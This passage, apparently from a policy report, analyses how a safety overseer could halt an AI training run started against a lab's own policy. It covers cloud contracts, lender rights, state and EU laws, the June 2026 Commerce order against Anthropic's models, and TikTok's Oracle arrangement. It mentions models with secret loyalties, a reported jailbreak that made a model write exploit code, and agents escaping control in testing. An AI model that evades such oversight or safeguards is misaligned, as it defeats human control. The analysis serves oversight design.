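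This is close to the protection an overseer wants, since it discourages a provider and a lab from quietly rewriting their deal. But it differs from a three-party agreement because CoreWeave's subsidiaries made the promise and OpenAI did not sign the amendment. If the two companies changed their contract without the banks' consent, the change might still bind them both, but the borrowers would have broken the terms of a $2.6 billion loan. The banks can threaten to call in that loan, which a foundation that has lent nothing cannot do.

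The banks may also have an agreement that OpenAI did sign. A new OpenAI order counts towards the loan only if it refers to an "Interparty Agreement". The amendment doesn't give that agreement's terms, but lenders to power stations and other large projects often sign a direct agreement with the project's main customer. The customer typically promises to pay into an account the lenders control, to warn them before terminating the contract, and to get their consent before changing important terms. If the Interparty Agreement is similar, OpenAI has already accepted an outsider's rights over one of its computing contracts.

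CoreWeave's published contract with OpenAI has a confidentiality exception for lenders but none for overseers. Under section 13(a), CoreWeave may tell its institutional lenders who the customer is and what kind of agreement they have, if it first notifies OpenAI in writing and the lenders keep the information confidential.

The lenders also have a separate institution carry out their decisions. U.S. Bank Trust Company holds the security on their behalf, signed the amendment at their written direction, and took no responsibility for checking whether the amendment complied with the loan's other terms. An overseer's foundation could hire a trust company on the same basis. Each lead bank keeps its consent right only while it holds more than half of its original share of the loan, and loses the right if it doesn't confirm this within one business day of a request. A lab could insist that an overseer's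 right lapse if the overseer stopped answering, though a single day would be dangerously short.

None of this gives the banks a reason to stop a training run. They want the machines on and the customer paying, so they might object to an overseer's right to stop a run. But the loan's terms suggest that a narrow right would not trouble them much. The main borrower has to keep the loan's income, including any money its owners add, at 85% or more of the forecast over three months. If fees lapsed whenever machines stopped and income was otherwise on target, every machine behind the loan could stand idle for about 13 days in a quarter before income fell below that level. Pausing one job for a day would barely affect income, and a stop would have no effect if the lab kept paying.

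CoreWeave's lenders got their rights because CoreWeave needed their money to buy chips. An overseer has no comparable bargaining power, so someone who has it would probably need to ask for rights on the overseer's behalf. A bank lending to the lab, or a large investor, could make its funding conditional on a signed agreement with the overseer.

| | Beneficiary clause | Three-party agreement | Escrow |
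|---|---|---|---|
| Who signs | The lab and the provider | The lab, the provider and the overseer | The lab, the overseer and the agent; also the provider if it must act on a release |
| Can the lab and the provider change it alone? | Often, unless the clause forbids it or the overseer has accepted or relied on it | No | No |
| Can the provider refuse because of a dispute with the lab? | Often, unless the clause rules this out | Only if the agreement allows it | It has nothing to refuse if the agent holds a key that the run needs |
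| Does the overseer have a copy? | Only if the companies give it one | Yes | Yes |
| What does the overseer take on? | Usually nothing | Duties of confidentiality and proper notice, and perhaps some liability | The same, plus the agent's fees if the lab doesn't pay them |
| How fast can it stop a run? | As fast as the clause requires | As fast as the agreement requires; banks' usual one or two days would be too slow | Immediately if the run needs a release to start; otherwise only if the lab has no time to object |
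| Does it work at another provider? | No | Only if that provider also signs | Yes, for a key to an encrypted model; otherwise no |
| Main weakness | The companies may cancel it | The provider has to agree to sign | The agent may wait for certainty |

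## Powers a regulator can use on the provider

A legislature could give an overseer the leverage that CoreWeave's lenders got by lending money. It might require the lab to follow its own published policy, give a public authority power over the provider, or require the lab and the provider to include certain terms in their contract.

CoreWeave is allowed to suspend OpenAI's service on a binding demand from CoreWeave's regulator, so that regulator could stop a job without anyone amending the contract. An authority that regulates only OpenAI would have to go to court first, as would the enforcers of most AI laws.

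### Laws that bind the lab to its own policy

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, comes closest to making a training policy legally binding. It covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2026), reproduced by Counsel Stack, sets a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation for a lab that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". Only the state's attorney general may sue. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

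A lab could put the safety committee's approval rule into this framework, where it must already explain how it protects unreleased models from unauthorised modification, including by people inside the company. The unapproved run would then break state law as well as company policy. But the leadership usually writes the framework and can change it, and SB 53 gives a lab 30 days after a material change to publish the new version and the reasons for the change. A chief executive might therefore drop the approval rule and finish the run before announcing the change.

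The law's definition of catastrophic risk is also a poor fit for secret loyalties. It requires a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. A model that quietly favours one executive might never pose such a risk. If the lab had voluntarily included a rule against such models in its framework, its lawyers could argue that the penalty covers only the parts the law requires.

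The $1 million penalty is also small. At SpaceX's June prices, it is about four times the cost of the unapproved run, but Anthropic would pay SpaceX that much every 35 minutes under their whole contract.

Outsiders can complain about a breach but can't sue over it. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 over its GPT-5.3-Codex model, and OpenAI denied it, according to Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (2026). The law makes it easier for the attorney general to hear about a breach. According to the law firm ZwillGen, a developer may not stop covered employees from disclosing information if the employees have reasonable cause to believe the developer has violated the law. An engineer who saw the unapproved run could report it, but the report would not pause the run.

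New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that it covers companies with over $500 million in annual revenue, and that Illinois's SB 315 also starts in 2027. According to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026), an office in the Department of Financial Services handles registration and receives reports of critical safety incidents, which developers must make within 72 hours. The attorney general can sue large developers for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Violations include materially false or misleading statements about whether a developer complies with its own framework. If a chief executive hid the unapproved run by publicly claiming compliance, the penalty could therefore exceed the cost of the run.

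The EU's AI Act allows much larger penalties. Its rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2, 2026. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a lab with $20 billion in revenue could be fined $600 million. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce systemic risks. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model, and require a developer to restrict or withdraw it. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or development before they reach the market, so it might not cover a model that a chief executive trained for private use.

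None of these three laws requires a cloud provider to enforce a customer's policy. The EU Act imposes duties on a "provider", but it uses that word for the company that develops the model. Google, Amazon and Microsoft have duties under these laws because they develop models themselves, not because they rent computers to Anthropic. Their shares in Anthropic do not change this under SB 53, because the law defines an affiliate by control, which a minority investor normally lacks (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025).

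The laws strengthen the arguments of a provider that already has doubts. Violating a policy inside an SB 53 framework, unlike violating an ordinary training policy, might let CoreWeave invoke OpenAI's warranty that it will not break the law. Under the Meta contract, CoreWeave might even be able to terminate. A chief executive who skips the committee to beat a rival to market is also harder to defend if doing so breaks the law. Delaware courts treat an officer who knowingly makes a company break the law as acting in bad faith, even if the company profits. These arguments give the committee chair's letter more weight, but they don't give CoreWeave a right to switch off OpenAI's machines.

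### The shutdown duty in SB 1047

California's legislature came close to regulating providers directly. It passed SB 1047 in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the next month. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) lists it as defunct. The bill mostly concerned developers, but one section covered anyone operating a large computing cluster. When a customer used enough computing to train one of the largest models, the operator would have had to:

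- identify the customer and how it paid
- assess whether the customer intended to train such a model
- record the internet addresses from which the customer used or managed the service, and when
- keep these records for seven years and give them to the attorney general on request
- be able to promptly shut down all the resources the customer was using to train or run models

An analysis by the California State Assembly listed the shutdown ability among the bill's "know your customer" requirements. The final bill applied these duties only if a customer was using enough computing to train a model with more than 10^26 operations. If each chip performs 10^15 operations a second, the unapproved run would take about 1.8 × 10^23 operations, less than a five-hundredth of that threshold. But a customer of OpenAI's size would have met the threshold through its other work, so CoreWeave would have needed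 the means to shut it down.

The bill did not say who could order CoreWeave to use those means. The section required an operator to have a switch, but gave neither the attorney general nor a lab's safety committee the right to have it used. The attorney general would have needed an injunction, and the committee chair would still have had only a letter to rely on.

The duty would still have been useful. A provider that has never tested a shutdown may not know how long one takes or how to stop one customer without disrupting the others. The record of internet addresses could also have helped show which of the lab's administrators started a run. A new law could keep these duties and add a list of people whose instructions the operator must obey.

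### The know-your-customer rule for cloud companies

The Commerce Department's January 2024 proposal for identity checks at cloud companies would have given the government direct power over providers, but only for foreign customers. According to *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024), providers would also have had to report foreign customers' large training runs, with the expected computing power and dates. The government could have used "special measures" to make a provider close or refuse an account if the customer was a malicious cyber actor or came from a country with a record of sponsoring such activity.

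Commerce had planned to finish the rule by the end of 2024 but had not done so when President Trump revoked the 2023 order behind the reporting of training runs. The revocation did not affect the identity checks' legal basis, an earlier order that Trump had signed in January 2021. Both orders relied heavily on a 1970s law that gives the president emergency powers over foreign threats, which makes it a poor fit for policing whether an American lab follows its own rules.

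Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, had proposed a broader scheme in which providers would monitor the largest users of computing, report those that matched a high-risk profile and refuse service to those the government named. They preferred controls on rented computing to controls on chip sales partly because a provider can cut off access "at any stage", while an exporter can't retrieve a chip it has sold. They also suggested extending the scheme to technology companies that train on their own machines. That would cover Google DeepMind, which has no independent provider.

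Checking a customer's identity doesn't protect against a rogue chief executive, because CoreWeave already knows that its customer is OpenAI. International standards against money laundering require banks to verify both a customer's identity and the authority of anyone who claims to act for that customer. A rule for cloud companies could copy the second check. For large training runs, the provider would have to keep an up-to-date list, approved by the lab's board, of the people whose joint signature it needs.

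### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

The US government showed in June 2026 that it can quickly make a leading lab withdraw its models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, it received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to deny access to every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic withdrew both models worldwide within hours, according to Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. It cut off everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time.

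Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter, which was sent to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also offered Fable 5 through their clouds, but Anthropic told its customers that it was restricting access itself. The government therefore relied on Anthropic's leadership to carry out the order. That worked because the leadership chose to comply, but it would be a poor way to restrain a chief executive whom the government suspected.

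Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that immediately requires one company to get a licence for a particular export. It had often used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. This one cited a rule on exports for military intelligence in countries such as Russia and China, and a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether either applies, because a user who queries a model never receives the model itself. A company called Legion Legaltech sued the government on similar grounds on June 23.

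The dispute began when researchers at Amazon, a cloud provider, found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that made the model identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one. The government learned of their report. According to the administration's account, as given by Rozenshtein, it asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Anthropic replies in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same exploit. Amazon's findings alarmed officials, and Amazon needed no contractual right over Anthropic's account to have this effect.

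Commerce withdrew the order in stages. On June 26 it let named organisations use Mythos 5 again, saying that talks had "yielded significant progress", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On June 30 it lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also promised to look for security risks, tell the government about malicious activity and work with it on rules for future models. techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reported that Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments.

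The same tool would not stop the unapproved run, because the order restricted access to finished models. An American lab doesn't export anything by training a model in an American data center. However, Rozenshtein points out that a control on a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, would apply to employees who are neither citizens nor permanent residents, so it could remove some of the people doing the training.

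Commerce could not easily send such a letter to the cloud provider either, because its export rules have treated cloud computing as a service outside their scope. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend those rules to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. Even that bill would not cover a run that an American chief executive orders in the United States.

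### Contract terms that EU law requires of banks

Financial regulators already oversee firms that run important systems on other companies' computers. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 17, 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to include certain terms in their contracts with technology suppliers, including cloud companies.

Under Article 30, every such contract must describe the service, specify where the supplier will process data, and require notice before that location changes. It must guarantee access to the financial firm's data for the firm if the supplier becomes insolvent or the contract ends. The supplier must also promise to cooperate fully with the firm's regulators and anyone they appoint.

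The terms are stricter where the service supports a critical or important function. The firm, an auditor it chooses and its regulator must have unrestricted rights to enter, inspect and audit. They may copy relevant documents on site if the documents are critical to the supplier's operations. Other contract terms may not obstruct these rights, so a confidentiality clause like OpenAI's could not stop a regulator from inspecting. If an inspection would affect the supplier's other customers, the parties can agree on another form of assurance. The contract must also provide for a transition period so that the firm can move elsewhere without disrupting its service.

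DORA also gives European regulators direct oversight of the most important suppliers. In November 2025 they designated 19, including the European cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. A lead overseer can inspect these companies and demand information from them. If a company doesn't cooperate, the overseer can charge it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay, for up to six months. The overseer can recommend changes to how the company manages its risks, but can't order them. If the company ignores a serious recommendation, national regulators can, as a last resort, make financial firms suspend or end their use of the service.

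So even this powerful regime doesn't let a regulator tell Amazon to refuse a bank's order. The regulator can inspect the provider to get information, but it has to go through the customer to halt a service. If the same terms applied to an AI lab, they would let an inspector read CoreWeave's records after the unapproved run but would not stop the run.

European banking law can change whose orders the provider follows. When a bank is in serious trouble, its supervisor can appoint a temporary administrator. The administrator may replace the bank's management, or the supervisor may require the management to get the administrator's consent for certain decisions. If the bank's former chief executive then sent the cloud provider an order, the provider could refuse it because the administrator now represented the bank, its customer. Under DORA, the provider would also have promised to cooperate with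 the administrator.

No AI law has an equivalent. A legislature could create one on a small scale by letting a regulator or court appoint a person whose signature the lab needs for large training runs. That would suit a lab whose leadership was already under investigation, but it would be too slow to stop a first offence that lasts a day.

### Promises that record-keepers make to the SEC

American securities law more closely matches one part of an overseer's right, the preservation of evidence. Under Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), stockbroking firms must keep certain records, mostly for three or six years. A firm's electronic system must either prevent records from being altered or erased, or log every change so that the original can be recovered.

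Brokers often store these records with an outside company, and a dishonest broker might tell that company not to cooperate with an investigation. The rule therefore requires the company to file a signed undertaking with the SEC in advance. In the traditional form, the company promises to let the SEC's representatives examine the records during business hours and to supply copies promptly.

Cloud companies had trouble signing that promise because they often can't read the encrypted records they store. In 2022 the SEC added a second form for brokers that can reach their own records without the cloud company's help. The cloud company acknowledges that the records belong to the broker, and the broker consents to the cloud company's promises. The cloud company promises to help the SEC as far as it can and not to "impede or prevent" its access. It makes a similar promise for a court-appointed trustee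 liquidating the broker.

This is a good model for a lab's training records because the customer consents only once, as in a bank control agreement. Suppose California required the same for large training runs, covering the job logs, the approval files, and the saved data and models. When the committee learned of the unapproved run on the second day, the chief executive could not lawfully order the provider to delete or withhold the evidence, and the provider could cite its undertaking to refuse. The provider would have no similar basis for refusing the run itself, just as a broker's storage company has no right to block a suspicious trade.

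Before the 2022 changes, a broker that kept its records electronically needed an outside party with access to those records to promise to produce them if the broker failed to. The SEC now lets a broker name one of its own senior executives instead. That may be convenient for an honest firm, but the same arrangement in an AI lab would give control of the evidence back to the people the rule was meant to check.

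### What each power adds

| Law or action | Whom it addresses | Could the provider rely on it to refuse the chief executive's order? | What else it yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | The lab | No, though a breach of SB 53 may support questions under the contract | Reports and penalties |
| EU AI Act | The developer of the model | No | Documents, evaluations, large fines and limits on release |
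| SB 1047 (vetoed) | The lab and the provider | Only with a court order | Customer records and a working means of shutdown |
| Know-your-customer rule (never finished) | The provider | Only for foreign customers the government had named | Identity checks and reports of training runs |
| June 2026 export order | The lab | No | Withdrawal of finished models |
| DORA | Financial firms, and their suppliers by contract | No, unless an administrator has taken over the customer | Inspection and copies of documents |
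| SEC Rule 17a-4 | Brokers and the firms that store their records | Yes, for orders to destroy or withhold records | Preservation and disclosure |

A law that could stop the unapproved run would combine several of these rules. It would require every contract for large-scale training to include the approval condition, as DORA requires for inspection rights. The provider would file its promise with a regulator, as under Rule 17a-4, and would have to show that it could stop a run. If the lab and provider amended the contract to remove the condition, the statute would restore it, as New York's wage law does for the fire-alarm technicians. The overseer could then send the stop instruction within minutes, and the regulator would act only if the provider ignored it.

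### Objections

Early critics of the know-your-customer rule complained about privacy. Allison and Triolo expected providers to ask customers for sensitive details the providers didn't already have, such as how the customers tested their models and whether they had been hacked. A group of French AI experts warned President Macron that the American plans endangered trade secrets. An American lab might have the same fear about its own government, especially if officials could pass what they learned to a rival or the military.

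Much of this concern is about reporting, but a regulator needs very little of it to stop a job. To enforce an approval rule, the regulator needs to know only which job the provider ran and whether it had a valid signature. Inspecting the data or the model is a separate power, and a law could allow it only when a judge agrees there is evidence of a breach.

Regulators may also know too little to use their powers well. New York's AI oversight office made its first full-time hire in September 2026, less than four months before the RAISE Act takes effect (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The governor was already talking about requiring a "kill switch". California's Attorney General says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents over 80 times during testing, but that the company has refused to give details of all the incidents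 it knows about. The June dispute was about whether one technique for getting around a filter was dangerous. Anthropic says Commerce's own testing centre later agreed that Anthropic's safeguards were extremely strong.

New York plans to fund its oversight by charging large developers, which should help with staffing. Giving regulators a simpler task is a more reliable solution. A clerk can check whether a run had the signature that the lab's own policy requires, while judging whether a model is dangerous takes experts. Choosing a threshold also takes experts, since Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* notes that developers can stay below a computing limit or improve a model cheaply after its main training. But a regulator limited to checking signatures can do nothing about a lab whose policy is weak.

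The objection about political misuse is harder to answer because there was an example in June. Commerce acted through an unpublished letter, and Rozenshtein reports that the department had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar abilities. The Department of War had already labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in February. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) called the order's breadth unprecedented and noted speculation that the government was targeting the company. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter to Lutnick, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that any regulatory choke point will become a political tool for whoever is next in office.

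Power over training could be more dangerous than power over releases. An official who could stop every large training run might demand a secret loyalty in the model as a condition of letting the run continue. Forethought listed government officials among the people who might want to plant such a loyalty.

The risk is much smaller if the official, like a private overseer, may only pause a named job that breaks the lab's own policy. A statute could require published reasons and make the pause lapse after a few days unless a judge extended it. Anthropic protested against the June order but accepted the general idea, telling AP in *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent and fair statutory process.

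Even with these limits, officials could still press a lab to write the policy they wanted. But the government has power over labs even without a narrow law. An executive order of June 2, 2026 set up an officially voluntary framework for reviewing new models, and Just Security argues that a mandatory one would need a statute. Ten days later, the Commerce Department forced two models offline anyway, under export rules written for other purposes. In August the administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework and declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). A lab that fears political control has more to lose from secret rules and improvised orders than from a published law that lets an independent overseer pause one job.

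## TikTok and Oracle: a cloud company set to check its own customer

The nearest precedent for making a cloud provider police how its customer builds a model comes from TikTok, the video app. TikTok picks each user's videos with a recommendation engine, software that gathers candidate videos and ranks them with machine-learning models. TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, originally wrote the engine's code. American officials feared that the Chinese government could use ByteDance to collect data on TikTok's 170 million American users or secretly change what they watched. An engine manipulated in this way would resemble an AI model with a secret loyalty, since it would serve someone whose influence its users couldn't see. TikTok proposed that Oracle, whose cloud would host the American service, should inspect the code and monitor the engine.

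The dispute grew out of ByteDance's 2017 purchase of another app, Musical.ly. CFIUS, a committee of federal agencies that reviews foreign investments for security risks, investigated the purchase, and in August 2020 President Trump ordered ByteDance to sell the assets behind TikTok's American service. The next month, Axios' *Scoop* (2020) described a compromise that would have given the American business a government-approved board and made Oracle and Walmart part-owners of a new global TikTok company. The compromise never took effect, and ByteDance challenged the order in court. The court paused the case in February 2021 so ByteDance and the government could negotiate. By TikTok's count, they held at least 14 meetings or calls, and TikTok sent its last draft in August 2022.

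### Who could instruct Oracle

The draft, which the Supreme Court's *Joint Appendix* (2024) reproduces, was an agreement between TikTok's companies and the CFIUS agencies that would monitor them. Oracle was not going to sign it. Oracle's duties would have come from a separate services contract with TikTok, and TikTok would have promised the government to enforce that contract. Oracle would therefore still have worked for the customer it was checking, but the draft removed most of the ways a customer normally controls a supplier:

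- TikTok could not sign or amend Oracle's contract if the agencies objected, and the agencies could order amendments to secure compliance.
- TikTok could not dismiss Oracle without the agencies' written consent, and could ask for it only with evidence that Oracle had broken the contract. The agencies could have Oracle replaced at their own discretion.
- TikTok had to pay Oracle enough to do the work, at standard industry rates. If Oracle reported a shortfall that ByteDance failed to fix, the service could be forced to close.
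- ByteDance could not stop Oracle from talking to the government, even without ByteDance's knowledge.
- Oracle could not acquire shares in TikTok or ByteDance once the agreement took effect.

Oracle would have reported malicious code to the agencies before telling ByteDance, whereas CoreWeave must normally inform its customer, OpenAI, as soon as it suspends service. An overseer of an AI lab would also want to hear before the lab does, because a chief executive who is warned has time to delete the evidence.

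TikTok would also have created an American subsidiary, TikTok U.S. Data Security, to protect user data and run the American service. Its three directors had to be American citizens with no past or present ties to ByteDance. The agencies could reject any nominee and have a director removed within two days. The directors would owe their duties only to the subsidiary and the agencies, and had to give priority to national security as the agencies defined it. Ama Adams, a partner at the law firm Ropes & Gray (2023), called some of the government's other powers, including inspections and an outside monitor, fairly typical. But she said she had never seen wording that went so far in giving a company's structure "allegiance to the United States".

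If Oracle and the subsidiary disagreed about whether code was secure, the subsidiary's security committee would decide, unless Oracle took the question to the agencies, whose view would then prevail. A lab's agreement with its provider could easily use the same rule, with a foundation replacing the agencies.

Two details of this arrangement would suit a lab less well. TikTok nominated the directors and negotiated their pay, which could include stock in its own group, giving them the same conflict of interest as the OpenAI Foundation. If the agencies did not respond within 21 days about a director, or 45 days about Oracle's contract, their silence counted as consent. A busy overseer could approve something by accident that way, so silence should count as a refusal.

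### What Oracle would check

ByteDance would give Oracle all the code for the American service, and Oracle's engineers would check it for security flaws and malicious code. Only Oracle and the subsidiary could compile the code into a program that a machine can run, so ByteDance couldn't show Oracle one version and run another. Oracle would digitally sign an inventory of each version's components, and TikTok could deploy only signed versions. A cloud provider could require a similar signed approval before a large training run, but in TikTok's case the provider itself would do the signing.

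Oracle had to finish inspecting each update to the phone app before users received it. It could finish inspecting new code for the servers, where the recommendation engine runs, up to 30 days after that code went live. The first full inspection was due within 180 days of the subsidiary's launch, which could come 180 days after the agreement took effect. The government might therefore have waited nearly a year for a complete review of code that was already in use.

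The draft also required the engine to be trained entirely in Oracle's cloud. Oracle would periodically test whether the engine's rules and algorithms matched the documentation the subsidiary had provided. Oracle could not base an adverse finding solely on which videos the engine recommended, because a learning system's results can vary without tampering. If ByteDance failed to correct a problem, the agencies could make the finding public.

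That restriction would seriously weaken an agreement about secret loyalties. A model's answers may be the first sign that it favours somebody, and a model trained on slanted data could still match an accurate description of its algorithm. A lab's overseer should be able to act on suspicious output, at least by pausing training while someone examines the data.

A second reviewer, the source code inspector, would check Oracle's work. Oracle and the subsidiary would choose this firm, subject to the agencies' objection. TikTok would put money for the inspector's fees into escrow every year, which would protect them from a sudden cut. The agencies would be third-party beneficiaries of the inspector's contract.

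### The power to halt the service

| Power | What sets it off | How fast it works | Who could prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle refuses an app update | Oracle has not finished its review, or finds a problem | Before users get the update | The security committee, or the agencies if Oracle appeals to them |
| Oracle suspends the service | ByteDance refuses or ignores a change to the code, and Oracle sees no other way to secure compliance | Two to four days after Oracle gives notice | ByteDance by fixing the problem, the agencies by a waiver, or a majority of the security committee |
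| "Temporary Stop" | A listed event, such as deploying code that Oracle has not reviewed or denying Oracle access | Within three days of the event | The agencies, for some of the events |

In a Temporary Stop, TikTok's companies would have to block users from the service and make Oracle block them too. Many of the listed events began with a report from Oracle, which could therefore set off a shutdown that its customer had agreed to in advance. For several events, the agencies could call off a stop that would otherwise follow automatically. Despite the nickname "kill switch", they had no general power to order a stop just because they thought the app was dangerous.

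Neither shutdown would be fast enough for a lab. If the chief executive's unapproved run counted as a listed event, the three-day limit would expire two days after the run finished. The signature rule would work better if the provider had to check before the run started, rather than within 30 days afterwards.

### Why the government refused

The government rejected the draft, and in April 2024 Congress passed a law that would ban TikTok unless ByteDance gave up control of it. TikTok sued, but the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the law on December 6 in *TikTok Inc. and ByteDance Ltd. v. Merrick B. Garland* (2024). According to the ruling, the government objected that under the draft some American data would still flow to China and ByteDance's executives would still direct much of the American business. The government also thought that it couldn't monitor compliance well enough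 to deter violations, and that the agreement "would ultimately have relied on the Executive Branch trusting ByteDance".

TikTok and the government disagreed about Oracle's code review. TikTok argued that Oracle could use standard industry methods to speed up the work, and pointed to the 180-day deadline. After long technical discussions with Oracle, the government still doubted that the review would be adequate, despite the company's "considerable resources". The government added that even if Oracle could verify every line, China might exert influence through the platform's commercial features, which a code review would not reveal.

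The government also predicted that the subsidiary's staff would give in to ByteDance's demands, even if they knew Beijing was behind those demands. It considered the Temporary Stop too narrow because officials could not shut the app down based on their own assessment of the risk. TikTok replied that no CFIUS agreement had contained a unilateral remedy of that size. Its lawyers also complained that CFIUS "ceased any substantive negotiations" after receiving the August 2022 draft, according to the Dayton Daily News.

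The court sided with the government without finding that Oracle's review would have failed. It treated the dispute as a national security judgment, on which judges should defer to the elected branches. The government acknowledged having no specific intelligence that China had made TikTok manipulate content in the United States, though it said ByteDance had censored content elsewhere at China's request. The ruling is therefore weak evidence of what a cloud provider can do, though it is good evidence of what a suspicious government will accept.

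The objection about the amount of code mostly doesn't apply to the scheme for a lab, because the provider checks a committee's signature and doesn't have to understand the code. But the committee has to understand the run before it signs, and it could have the same trouble as Oracle if a lab gave it a vast, constantly changing body of code. The prediction about the staff applies more directly, because someone who works for the lab, or hopes to work there again, might not refuse the chief executive even when an agreement requires it.

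The D.C. Circuit also warned that a government power to stop a major communications platform would raise its own free-speech questions. A regulator with power over a language model's training might face the same questions, but a private overseer would largely avoid them because the First Amendment restrains the government.

### The joint venture of 2026

TikTok had meanwhile adopted parts of its plan voluntarily. It moved the American service to Oracle's cloud and reported that Oracle had full access to its source code. But ByteDance's employees, some of them in China, kept writing the code. Without a signed agreement, the government also had no contractual right to make TikTok keep these measures in place.

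The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, and President Trump delayed enforcing it while his administration negotiated. That September, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) outlined a deal. ByteDance would keep less than 20% of a new American company, choose one of its seven directors, and have no place on its security committee. Oracle would "independently monitor and assure the safety" of TikTok's American operations.

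TikTok announced the finished deal on January 23, 2026. ByteDance holds 19.9% of the new company, TikTok USDS Joint Venture, which makes it the largest shareholder, according to Trivium China's *TikTok announces deal to keep its US operation* (2026). American investors hold a majority, and the owners include Oracle and the private equity firm Silver Lake. The chief executive, Adam Presser, and the head of security, Will Farrell, both came from TikTok, according to Cloudwards' *ByteDance Announces U.S. TikTok Deal; Creation of American TikTok Joint Venture*.

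Oracle's role seems to have become less independent between the outline and the final announcement. According to Dawn, a White House official said in September that the security provider would inspect a copy of the recommendation algorithm and retrain it on American users' data. In the January announcement, which Silver Lake published, the joint venture retrains, tests and updates the algorithm, and Oracle's cloud holds it. The venture also reviews the source code, "assisted by" Oracle, so on that description Oracle is helping the venture to check itself.

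Oracle therefore appears to report to the venture, at least for its everyday work. Any duty to also report to the government would have to come from the deal's other agreements. CFIUS must approve the agreements with investors, and the Attorney General represents the government under the overall framework, according to the House Republican Policy Committee. But the government has no seat on the board, and a White House official ruled out a golden share, a special share that usually carries a veto, according to Bloomberg Law's *No Golden Share For US in TikTok Deal, White House Says* (2025). On this point the government accepted less control than TikTok had offered in the 2022 draft, which would have let the agencies reject all three directors of the subsidiary.

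The deal also left e-commerce, advertising and marketing with TikTok's existing American companies, outside the venture. In court, the government had warned that China could use commercial features to exert influence that a code review would miss. Fortune (2026) observed that the deal will keep earning ByteDance significant revenue and closely resembles the plan ByteDance had proposed years earlier. The main difference is who owns the company that runs the American service.

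Cases where Oracle blocked an update, or reported a problem the venture wanted to keep quiet, would be good evidence that its oversight is real. Certificates that the venture follows its own procedures would be weaker evidence, since Oracle helps carry out those procedures and profits if the venture does well.

### What an AI lab could copy

A lab could copy the subsidiary from the 2022 draft by putting its cloud contracts into a separate company whose directors the chief executive could neither choose nor remove. A foundation would approve those directors, as the CFIUS agencies would have done. The subsidiary would then be the provider's customer, so an order to pause a job would come from the customer. Even a contract like CoreWeave's could accommodate that, because it allows suspension at the customer's request.

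The chief executive's engineers would have to ask the subsidiary for the 2,048 chips. The subsidiary would check for the safety committee's approval, find none, and refuse them access. The lab would still pay the bills, so it would need to commit enough money in advance, as ByteDance did. The lab would also have to rent all its training machines through the subsidiary.

A lab's subsidiary would be harder to keep separate than TikTok's. TikTok's draft guarded against control by a foreign parent company, so it could exclude anyone who had worked for ByteDance and require separate offices. At a lab, the concern is control by the chief executive, who works alongside the people who would run the subsidiary and may have hired many of them. A rule against ties to the chief executive would exclude many of the staff who understand the lab's training.

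A lab's overseer also has none of the government's leverage. TikTok offered these terms while it faced an order to sell, and the government could eventually threaten to ban the app. Even so, the government would not rely on a provider to watch an owner it distrusted, and insisted on a change of ownership. The equivalent for a lab would be to replace its chief executive. OpenAI's board tried this, but the chief executive it removed was reinstated five days later.

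Oracle's shareholding is the clearest warning. The 2022 draft prohibited Oracle from gaining a stake in the business it was checking, but less than four years later Oracle owned part of the venture. Amazon and Google already own shares in Anthropic, so neither would meet the 2022 condition. The source code inspector, with its fees in escrow, is a better model for whoever judges a training run.

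## When the overseer and the executive give opposite orders

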